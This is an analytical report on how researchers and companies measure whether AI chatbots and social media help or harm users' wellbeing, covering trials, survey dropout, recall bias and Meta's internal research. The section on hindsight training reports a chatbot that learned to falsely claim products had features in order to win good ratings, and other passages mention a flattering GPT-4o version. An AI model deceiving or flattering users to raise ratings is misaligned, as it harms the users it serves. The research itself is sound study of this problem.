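A company can't rely on a statistical check to reveal when a surrogate index is unreliable. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, tested a surrogate index on data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The estimates were off by 24.9 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 7.2 percent of the time. A check designed to detect the problem did so in only 11 percent of trials. The check did detect a violation in a dataset of 14 million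 users, but that did not make the index accurate.

Chen recommends a method that uses real outcomes to correct the predictions. Applied to wellbeing, it would combine a survey of some users with ratings from everyone:

Effect = survey difference + λ × (predicted difference for everyone − predicted difference for those surveyed)

The predictions come from ratings, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on them. If the company surveys a random sample, the part in brackets averages zero, so biased ratings can't bias the result, and the ratings only help to reduce noise. The reduction is small when ratings are weakly related to wellbeing. A correlation of 0.3 between ratings and survey answers lowers the variance by at most 9 percent. The protection against bias depends on random sampling, and the people who answer surveys are rarely a random sample.

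Research on revenue suggests that what a company optimizes matters. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index estimated effects on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual figures did. But choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

### Testing a year of changes at once

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least a few. A company could keep the sample size manageable by testing a year's changes together. It would keep a randomized holdout group that received none of the changes, and compare that group's survey answers with other users' at the end of the year. Suppose the company makes 26 changes in a year using quick measures, and each improves wellbeing by 0.005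 SD. Checking one of them would take 628,000 answers per group. If the effects simply add, the total is 0.13 SD, and checking it would take only about 930 answers per group.

Such a test can show whether a year of changes that raised scores left people any better off, but it can't identify which changes helped, and the benefits of some may mask the harm from others. If the quick measures predicted a gain of 0.13 SD and the survey shows nothing close to that, the company has reason to stop relying on those measures and to run larger tests on the changes that raised them most.

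## A British trial of AI advice with a survey weeks later

A company can also check a quick measure by surveying the same people again a few weeks later. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, did this with people who had asked a chatbot for personal advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them followed the advice, but two to three weeks later they were no better off than people who had chatted with the AI about a hobby.

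The trial insulated its measurements in several ways. A body outside OpenAI ran it, assigned people to groups at random, and kept the conversations and survey answers on its own systems, so OpenAI could not train on them. The chatbot was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, almost a year older than the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

### Nine kinds of conversation

The institute recruited 2,309 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It excluded seven who seemed to be using AI to write their messages, which left 2,302. The trial then ran as follows:

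1. Participants answered questions about their mood and wellbeing. They chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 more questions about it.
2. Each person had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o in one of nine conditions, chosen at random. In eight of them, GPT-4o gave advice on the person's topic. In the ninth, the control condition, it talked with them about a hobby or interest.
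3. Everyone answered the wellbeing questions again straight afterwards and rated the conversation.
4. Two to three weeks later, they answered the wellbeing questions a third time and said whether they had followed the advice.

The eight advice conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it gave specific or general advice, and whether it saw the person's details and earlier answers. A second AI model screened each reply and made GPT-4o replace any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, so the trial tested a slightly safer product than ordinary users get.

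In the advice conditions, 75.6 percent of people said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. Giving GPT-4o personal details raised this figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62 percent said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies to the hobby group, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed them.

In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o had flattered them. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason for a company not to treat how often people follow advice as a sign that the advice is good, or to use it to choose between versions.

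### Wellbeing at once and weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep, into one wellbeing score. One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Compared with the hobby chat | Just afterwards | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
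| Personalized advice only | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

The delayed survey showed no clear difference between people who had taken problems to an AI and those who had chatted about hobbies. People who had received personalized advice were doing slightly better than those who had received other advice, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), but no better than the hobby group. If the trial had stopped after the second survey, it would have suggested that taking problems to an AI is worse for people than chatting about hobbies.

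The early difference could mean that the advice lowered people's wellbeing or that the hobby chat raised it. Luettgau and colleagues describe it both ways in different parts of the paper. A group that had not talked to an AI would have helped settle this and shown whether either kind of chat had a lasting effect.

It isn't certain that the difference faded, because a constant difference of −0.05 would fit inside both intervals. Judging by the later interval, the trial could reliably have detected only an effect of about 0.08 SD or more, which is larger than the 0.060 SD improvement from leaving Facebook. Only a ninth of the participants were in the hobby group, so a trial of about 870 people split evenly would have been just as precise.

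The hobby group was still essential, because people's accounts of the benefit were misleading. The last survey asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, but the hobby group showed the same gap between followers and non-followers. Followers' wellbeing had also improved more than non-followers', by 0.11 in the advice conditions and 0.17 in the hobby group. A company that surveyed only its advice users would have seen what looked like a clear benefit from following the advice, and could easily have announced it as a success.

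The hobby group also makes false alarms less likely. In each condition, about 6 to 8 percent of people became noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety. Because the rates were similar, there is no sign that the advice caused the worsening.

### Why a difference shrinks

A delayed survey can show that a difference has shrunk, but not why. Suppose the hobby chat really did raise wellbeing by 0.09 SD. It may have put people in a cheerful mood that wore off in two hours, or it may have sent them back to painting or football, which did them real good for two weeks before they gave it up. The final survey would find no difference in either case. But if the effect declined steadily in both, the second would have given people about 170 times as much extra wellbeing in total.

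A difference between groups can also shrink because the control group catches up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot session of about 20 minutes that helps people question their beliefs about a breakup. They randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to surveys alone. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 points without it, a difference of 0.70 SD. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, a difference of 0.26 SD.

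The chatbot group had not relapsed. People in the other group had been getting over their breakups anyway, so the chatbot may have helped mainly by speeding up its users' recovery. A company that looked only at the difference after a month would undervalue the three weeks or so in which its users had suffered less.

The benefit of many brief treatments probably fades. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of 12 single-session digital treatments for depression. Nearly all of them helped at first, but only two still showed an effect after four weeks.

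More frequent surveys would make it easier to tell these patterns apart. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) surveyed 183 people on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 while they either talked to the companion chatbot Replika or played word games every day. They found no significant overall effect on social health. A similar schedule after a single conversation, starting the next morning, could help distinguish a mood that lasts two hours from a benefit that lasts two weeks, although each extra survey gives people another chance to drop out.

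### Who comes back

Of the British trial's 2,302 participants, 2,190 completed the final survey. A pay rise from at least £12 an hour to £18 helped keep them in the study. Other recent studies had higher dropout rates.

| Study | Delay | Invited or enrolled | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 2–3 weeks | 2,302 | 2,190 | 95% |
| Breakup chatbot | 7 days | 254 | 171 | 67% |
| Breakup chatbot | About 36 days | 203 | 173 | 85% |
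| Character.AI users | About 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

For the breakup trial's one-month survey, the researchers contacted only the 203 people who had finished everything on the first day, which makes the response rate seem higher than it was after a week. Of the original 254 people, 68 percent responded at one month.

The last row comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. By the second survey, 59.5 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. About 92 percent of the rest answered. The researchers also kept the 108 respondents who had stopped using the chatbots, whom a survey inside the app would have missed.

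People whose wellbeing was 1 SD higher at the start had about 27 percent lower odds of returning for the later survey, and those who used the chatbots 1 SD more intensively had about 37 percent lower odds. On its own, the first difference would make the returning group's starting wellbeing roughly 0.2 SD lower than the full group's. Comparing the full group's average in the first survey with the returning group's average in the later one would therefore show a fall in wellbeing even if nobody had changed.

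Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction to reduce this bias. They estimated each person's chance of returning, using characteristics such as age, wellbeing and the number of tasks completed on Prolific, and added a term based on that chance to their analysis of wellbeing. After the correction, people who kept up heavy chatbot use still tended to have slightly lower wellbeing and to spend less time with others in person. But the correction can't fully account for unmeasured causes of dropout. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use chatbots, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the difference.

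Even the lower rates in the table are better than most companies should expect. Prolific's members have signed up to answer surveys, and researchers often choose the most dependable among them. Guingrich and Graziano accepted only people with approval for at least 95 percent of their past work, and paid $110 for completing the study. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) went further. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, after turning away 82 people who had skipped too many questions or given too little variety in their answers. They sent three reminders for every session, paid a bonus to those who finished, and excluded anyone who missed a day.

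These methods suit research on how people respond to a chatbot, but they exclude users who ignore surveys. When Facebook surveyed its users about the value of the site, about 3 percent responded. People who have quit an app in annoyance have even less reason to answer a survey from the company that makes it.

Dropout also means a study has to start with more people. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires 6,300 answers per group, so a company would have to start with about 6,600 people per group if 95 percent came back, and about 17,000 if 37 percent did.

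### How much the missing answers could matter

Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how far uneven dropout could distort a randomized comparison. The deactivation experiment of Allcott and colleagues is a good example, because about 90 percent of its Facebook participants completed the final survey but the rates in the two groups differed by about two percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

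1. Take the group with the higher completion rate and divide the gap by that rate. Two points out of roughly 90 is about 2.2 percent.
2. Assume that this 2.2 percent answered only because of the group they were in. Nobody knows who they are.
3. Remove the highest 2.2 percent of scores from that group and compare the groups. Then restore those scores, remove the lowest 2.2 percent, and compare again.
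4. The two results are the bounds. The true effect on people who would have answered in either group should lie between them, apart from random error.

The method assumes that being in one group rather than the other never makes some people more likely to answer and others less likely.

If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top 2.2 percent lowers the average by about 0.054 SD. That is nearly as large as the 0.060 SD effect of leaving Facebook, and slightly larger than the raw difference of 0.052 SD from which the researchers calculated that effect. In the worst case, a gap of two points could therefore account for the entire result.

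The actual bias was probably much smaller. It would reach the bound only if the extra respondents were all the happiest people in their group, or all the unhappiest. If they were 0.5 SD less happy than the rest, they would change the average by only 0.011 SD. Allcott and colleagues also adjusted for how people had felt before the experiment, so dropout matters mainly if it is related to changes the first survey did not predict. Trimming only that unpredicted part would shift the average by about 0.042 SD at most, which is less than the raw difference.

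The percentage gap matters less than its size relative to the response rate, as the same calculation shows for two other studies.

| Study | Response rates | Share trimmed | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook | About 90%, two points apart | 2.2% | 0.054 SD |
| Breakup chatbot, 7 days | 65% and 69% | 5.6% | 0.12 SD |
| Facebook's no-ads group | 2.4% and 3.1% | 23% | 0.39 SD |

The breakup chatbot's effect after a week was too large for this kind of dropout to explain. In the survey of Facebook's no-ads group, the response rates differed by less than one point, but the bounds for a wellbeing score would still be too wide to be useful. Most product surveys have response rates closer to those in the Facebook survey.

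Luettgau and colleagues found no evidence that dropout differed between conditions, but with about 256 people in the hobby group, their test would have missed a two-point gap more often than not. Even with equal dropout rates, the comparison would be biased if the advice drove away people it had upset while the hobby chat drove away people it had bored.

### Remembering the past few weeks

Delayed surveys also rely on memory, and people remember a period differently from how they felt during it. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a medical procedure, and later to judge the whole experience. The later judgments depended mostly on the pain at its worst and at the end, and hardly at all on the procedure's length. Someone looking back on a month with a chatbot may similarly give too much weight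 to one memorable conversation or the last few days.

The British trial's short depression and anxiety scales also depend on memory, since their usual versions ask about the past two weeks. A 20-minute conversation can't change the two weeks before it, so any shift in those answers straight afterwards would have to come from people's current mood or their view of the past. Someone who answers three weeks after the conversation is describing only the second and third weeks, so a benefit that lasted five days would not appear.

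Random assignment removes memory errors only when they are the same in both groups. Suppose everyone remembers the past month as 0.20 SD better than it was. The error cancels when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. But suppose a chatbot reminds its users of their successes at the end of each week, and this makes them overestimate by 0.25 SD instead. If the real benefit is 0.05 SD, the measured benefit will be 0.10 SD, twice its real size.

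With yes-or-no questions, equal rates of error can still distort the gap between two results. If 30 percent of the people who had not followed the advice wrongly said that they had, perhaps to seem cooperative, the true rates behind the British figures of 75.6 and 59.5 percent would be about 65 and 42 percent. The gap would be 23 points instead of 16. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that faulty memory and the wish to make a good impression may have affected these answers.

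Researchers can rely less on people's memory by sending them short questions at random moments during the month. This works well for mood, but regret about a decision only makes sense once people know how it turned out.

### Training on hindsight

Delayed judgments could also be used to train a model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to do this without the wait. They start from the observation that when people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how things will turn out, and a chatbot can raise its ratings by making them too optimistic. The paper's two definitions can be put like this:

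Foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the user expects

Hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes a separate model predicts

A false promise increases the foresight value by changing what the user believes. It should not increase the hindsight value, because the separate model makes its predictions without seeing what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still affect the hindsight value through what the user decides to do, so it is rewarded for advice that leads to good decisions.

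The main experiment used an imaginary shop:

1. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model reveals the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K.
4. A simulated judge compares two such interactions and picks the better one. For standard training, the judge does this without seeing the outcome.
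5. The researchers train the chatbot to produce more interactions like the winners, using 10,000 comparisons.

With standard training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell. The chatbot learned to say that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two trained chatbots. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met their needs. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

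| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on the immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots, with the misleading one ahead by 0.05 SD. Once people knew the outcome, they preferred the other chatbot by about 0.79 SD. Among people who used the misleading chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the real benefit.

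This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but the shop was much simpler than most personal problems. All the training feedback came from simulated judges, and the people in the final test learned a plain fact within minutes. People can't check a list of features to find out whether they should have left their partner. Conversations about such things can also change the person directly, for instance by making them more dependent on the chatbot. The separate model will miss that harm if it doesn't use the conversation as input, but if it does, the chatbot may learn to influence its predictions.

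### Waiting for real outcomes

Some researchers want to train models on what actually happens to people. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes surveying users weeks after a conversation as part of a plan for an optional wellbeing mode. The paper describes three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for qualities that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging people to consider someone else's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their real results, such as how much people regret what they did.

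Critics could object that follow-up answers are noisy, sparse and a threat to privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which may affect people's lives without anyone checking. They want voluntary participation and minimal data collection.

Noise seems the harder problem. Suppose one conversation leaves its user 0.05 SD better off than another would have. If a company compares the wellbeing of two users, one from each conversation, the user who had the better conversation will score higher only 51.4 percent of the time. Training on such comparisons would be almost like training on coin flips, so the company would need a great many of them to learn anything.

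*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google researchers, adds that diaries and long-running panels are hard to scale up, and that so much else happens in people's lives that it is difficult to trace an outcome to a particular behavior of the model. Random assignment can show which of two versions left people better off, but not which of the hundreds of replies in a month made the difference.

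Questions about a particular decision should give a stronger signal than questions about life in general. In the shopping test, regret differed by 41 percentage points between the two chatbots, far more than anyone could expect in overall wellbeing. But the more closely a question refers to the advice, the more the answer depends on what the person thinks of the adviser. In the British trial, people who had followed the AI's advice about their problems said it had made them feel better, and people who had followed its suggestions about hobbies said so just as readily.

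## Studies run outside the company: a French experiment and others

Early in 2026, three economists in Paris asked thousands of people how pleasant their conversations with AI were and how lonely they felt. The answers about pleasantness were much more favorable to AI companies than the answers about loneliness. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that asking people to talk to an AI about personal matters every day for four weeks made them lonelier and less satisfied with life.

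### A month of daily conversations

The researchers set out their design in advance in a plan called *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026):

1. Bilendi, a French survey company, recruited adults from its online panel. They answered questions about their life satisfaction, loneliness, mood and social life.
2. The survey software picked half of them at random and asked them to hold at least one short conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice. The topics were personal, such as feelings, goals or worries.
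3. The other half carried on as usual, which for some people may have included talking to an AI.
4. About 28 days later, both groups answered the same questions again and said on how many days they had talked to an AI about personal matters.

The researchers planned for 10,000 people and expected a fifth of them to drop out. The remaining 8,000 would have given the study an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. In the end, 12,365 people took part (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Fortune).

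The people asked to talk to an AI used it substantially more for emotional and social purposes than the control group did. They also reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction, more depressive feelings and more dinners alone. The effects were harmful in every category of outcome but not necessarily large, because in a sample of this size even an effect of 0.06 SD, about what people gained by leaving Facebook, would usually be statistically significant.

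No AI company chose the questions or received the answers, which blocks the feedback and presentation routes. The question about dinners also partly protects against the respondent route. A month with a chatbot might change what someone means by "lonely", but it probably won't change how many dinners they remember eating alone in the past week.

Osmonbekov reports that the AI group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. A company that tuned its product on those ratings would have seen them rise while the insulated wellbeing measure fell. The difference is weaker evidence than the other results, though, because people who never talk to an AI about personal matters have no conversations to rate.

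Participants kept their own count of the days on which they had these conversations, and nobody could check it. Errors in the count could distort estimates of the effect per day of conversation. If the AI group reported 16 more days than the control group but really had only 8 more, dividing the total effect by the reported difference would give half the true effect per day.

### What the French design leaves open

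The experiment can't show which product or feature caused the harm. Participants picked their own tool, and people who picked ChatGPT probably differed from people who picked its French rival Le Chat, so a comparison of the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the tools. One bad product could account for most of the effect, or the cause could be something all the tools share, such as a tendency to agree with the user. A company therefore has reason to worry about its product but can't learn from this result what to change.

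The daily task itself may also have caused some of the harm. In their plan, Fréget and colleagues had considered that regular conversations about personal matters might make people dwell on their problems. But writing a diary might do that too, and the control group had no daily task. In a Canadian experiment that included such a comparison, some students texted a chatbot, some texted another student, and some kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks, although the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

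Assigned use may also differ from chosen use. Left to themselves, people may confide in a chatbot mainly when their friends are asleep or the problem is embarrassing. The French participants had to confide in one every day, including evenings when they could have called someone, so assigned use may have displaced more human contact. But the people most drawn to chatbots may be the most easily harmed by them, in which case the experiment understates the harm among regular users.

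Surveys of people who chose to use chatbots avoid this problem but can't establish cause. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one that followed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. People may turn to chatbots because they are already becoming lonelier. Dropout was also a problem, as only 979 people completed all four surveys.

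### The OpenAI and MIT trial

An earlier trial involving OpenAI had much better records of what people did but no group without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

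| | French experiment | OpenAI and MIT trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12,365 | 981 |
| AI product | Any | ChatGPT, using GPT-4o |
| What the researchers randomized | Whether they asked people to hold daily personal conversations | Text or voice, and type of topic |
| Group not asked to use AI | Yes | No |
| Record of use | Participants' own count of days | Minutes per day and over 300,000 messages |
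| AI company's role | None | Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI |

Both teams registered their plans in advance and published results that AI companies would not welcome. The French team also promised to release its code and anonymized survey data.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain the drop, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot.

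The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported differences between the assigned groups. People who used voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text, and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But the researchers had adjusted these comparisons for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the assignment. People typed for 4.35 minutes a day on average but spent 6.16 minutes with the expressive voice. The adjustment therefore compares an unusually keen user who typed for six minutes with an ordinary user who talked for six minutes, which loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. In a later version, the researchers reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

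People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and saw less of other people, whichever group they were in. This is only a correlation, because they chose how much to use it beyond the required five minutes. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab, includes the same caveat.

These findings neither confirm nor contradict the French ones, because the American trial compared ways of using ChatGPT, while the French experiment compared more personal AI use with less. The American trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest difference. With about 327 people for each of the three modes, the smallest it could detect was about 0.22 SD, or perhaps 0.13 SD after adjusting for the first survey.

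OpenAI also had usage logs, which the French team lacked. In a separate study, it used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and linked features of some users' conversations to their survey answers. It found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy voice users, who were more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. An outside survey of ordinary users would probably include too few of these people to study, and the researchers would have no logs to help find them.

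### Taking ChatGPT away

Outsiders can get some records without a company's help if users agree to install tracking software. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from their phones. It couldn't detect other AI services used on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants' own reports for those.

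People who went without AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely compared with the control group. They also saw more people in person. Most of them had mainly used AI for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. Two weeks after the study ended, when they were free to use AI again, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group.

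This experiment removed AI use that people had chosen, whereas the French one added use that they had not. Both suggest that AI use makes people lonelier, and their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone. But the French participants also became less satisfied with life and more depressed, while Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing. Their sample was small, however, and their last survey could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.2 SD or more in these outcomes.

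Their results also cast some doubt on whether long hours with a chatbot made heavy users lonely in the earlier trial. Giving up AI reduced loneliness about equally for heavy and lighter daily users, whereas heavy users should have gained more if their long hours were the cause. Some of the correlation may instead reflect who becomes a heavy user. But people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more from stopping, so damage may build up too slowly to show in a month-long study of new users.

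The main weakness is uneven dropout. In the 14-day group, 85.9 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the control group. Unequal pay is a likely reason, since the 14-day group could earn $80 for staying away for two weeks, 14 times the $5.71 that the control group could earn for one day. In the worst case, estimated with Lee bounds, this gap could shift the result by about 0.25 SD, more than twice the measured effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to people who resembled those who had left, so the real bias is probably much smaller. The Facebook deactivation study also paid its groups unequally, but its dropout gap was only about two points.

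### A standing panel

Each of these experiments lasted a few weeks, and nobody will run a new one after every product update. With a standing panel, researchers can keep asking the same people the same questions, whatever companies launch. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California does this for social media, using the nationally representative Understanding America Study.

Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023) had a sample of 1,965. It asks whether, on each platform, people have recently:

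- experienced something that affected them negatively
- learned something useful
- seen content they considered bad for the world
- felt meaningfully connected to a person or community.

Such questions are easier to answer accurately than a question about a platform's effect on one's whole life. They also allow comparisons between competitors, which a company's own survey usually can't provide. But the panel is too small to detect most changes in a single product. Suppose a fifth of the sample, 393 people, use a platform, and 10 percent of them report a negative experience. That share would have to reach about 17 percent by the next survey for the index to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Following the same people lowers that threshold somewhat. A periodic survey can also miss short-lived changes. OpenAI withdrew HH, its flattering version of GPT-4o, within days, and a panel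 would have detected it only if a survey had been under way at the time.

*Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences* uses the Neely-UAS Artificial Intelligence Index to examine how many people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, what they use them for and how they feel about them. A chatbot can improve users' feelings about it by flattering them, just as it can win a thumbs-up that way. A better use of the survey panel would be to track people's loneliness and life satisfaction before and after they start using a chatbot, although the decision to start would still not be random.

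The Neely Center says its indices are widely read inside technology companies. That could tempt companies to aim for a better score, but they can't choose who is on the panel or when its members answer.

### Access to company data under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act may eventually let outsiders link surveys to a company's own records. Article 40 allows researchers to request internal data from very large platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" or companies' efforts to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. National regulators decide who qualifies. In May 2026 the Commission was still meeting with companies to help launch the first requests. On August 31 it designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in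 *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the resulting obligations apply only from January 2027. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and whether it covers ordinary chats is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. If regulators agree, a researcher could plausibly survey consenting users and request their usage records. Even then, Article 40 would not let researchers assign people to different versions of a product. As of December 2026, researchers who want to link survey answers to ChatGPT use without OpenAI's cooperation still have to ask users for their records. In the deactivation study, 326 of the 442 people who answered the last survey agreed to share them.

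## Who controls the survey: Meta's internal research and the 2020 partnership

Researchers who work with a company can get records that outsiders lack, but the company may then control parts of the study. These can include choosing the questions and participants, setting how long to follow people, analyzing the answers, deciding whether to publish, and paying for the next study. Meta divided this control differently in three projects. It hired a survey firm for one, planned another with a university, and gave outside academics the final say over most of the third.

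### Project Mercury

In 2019 Meta began Project Mercury to study how its apps affected polarization, news consumption, wellbeing and daily social life, according to a brief in a federal lawsuit cited in Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people deactivate Facebook.

The results came out through the lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other social media companies. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who left Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison". The plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped further work, withheld the findings and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company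 had tainted them. An unnamed staff researcher allegedly disagreed, writing that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He may be right, since the participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better without it. But a flaw of this kind is a reason to run the study again, because researchers can reduce it. The 2020 deactivation experiment did so by having all participants leave for at least a week.

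The 2020 experiment also found a small improvement in how people felt, so the direction of Mercury's result is believable. The press reports give neither the number of participants nor the strength of the effects, so the size of the result can't be judged from them. Meta paid for the 2020 experiment, so it can't have been avoiding all research of this kind.

The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, even though it had this evidence. Mercury seems a weak basis for that charge, because the reported finding is about people who stopped using Facebook, and an average for all of them wouldn't show the effect on teenage girls.

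A hired survey firm can insulate the answers, but it usually can't publish the results without its client's permission, and it can't run a second study that nobody has ordered. The client's control over publication can mislead the public even when every survey is conducted honestly. Suppose a product lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD and a company commissions many surveys of 800 people per group. The typical random error in each survey is 0.05 SD, so about 16 percent of them will show a benefit by chance. If the company publishes only those, the average published result will be a gain of 0.026 SD.

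### The youth study

Documents made public in October 2026 in the same federal litigation concern an earlier stage of research, before the questions are fixed. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) quotes messages about the Youth Social Emotional Trends Study, a project of Meta and the University of Chicago. One researcher complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" the study.

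The researchers then asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that only had questions about "social support/positive outcomes", and whether adding more positive questions would help. They also asked the lawyers to confirm that they would reject "a longitudinal study of any kind", meaning one that follows the same people over time, and asked whether they could do one that was not specifically about using Facebook or Instagram.

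O'Connor, a philosopher of science who studies how technology companies influence research, calls this design bias and writes that studies asking only about positive outcomes cannot find negative ones. That is a little too strong, since such a study could find a drop in social support, but it would miss a rise in anxiety. A single survey also can't show whether the same teenagers are getting worse. A study of social media in general might find harm without showing how much of it came from Meta's products.

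These messages should be read with some caution. O'Connor is a critic of Meta and quotes only some of them. They show what the researchers thought the lawyers wanted but not the lawyers' reasons, and they don't show whether the study went ahead or, if it did, in what form.

The same documents include a discussion of how to word a survey about Meta itself. By O'Connor's account, Meta's staff preferred to ask whether the company shares parents' interests on young people's mental health, rather than how effective it is at solving the problems on its platforms. They objected, fairly, that the second question implies something is wrong. But they had also found that the company's own messages could shift answers to the first, which is a drawback in a measure meant to be insulated from the company.

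Working with a respected outside body doesn't solve this if the company steers the questions. In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), O'Connor describes Meta's plans to propose an assessment of youth mental health to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Meta hoped to "get credit" for the proposal and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, it would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". O'Connor does not report whether Meta carried out these plans.

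### What the courts have decided

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not withhold four internal documents from the District, which is suing the company over teenagers' mental health. Williams wrote in the *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" their research to reduce the company's liability. One of the documents concerns efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. It may refer to the Chicago study, which the order does not name.

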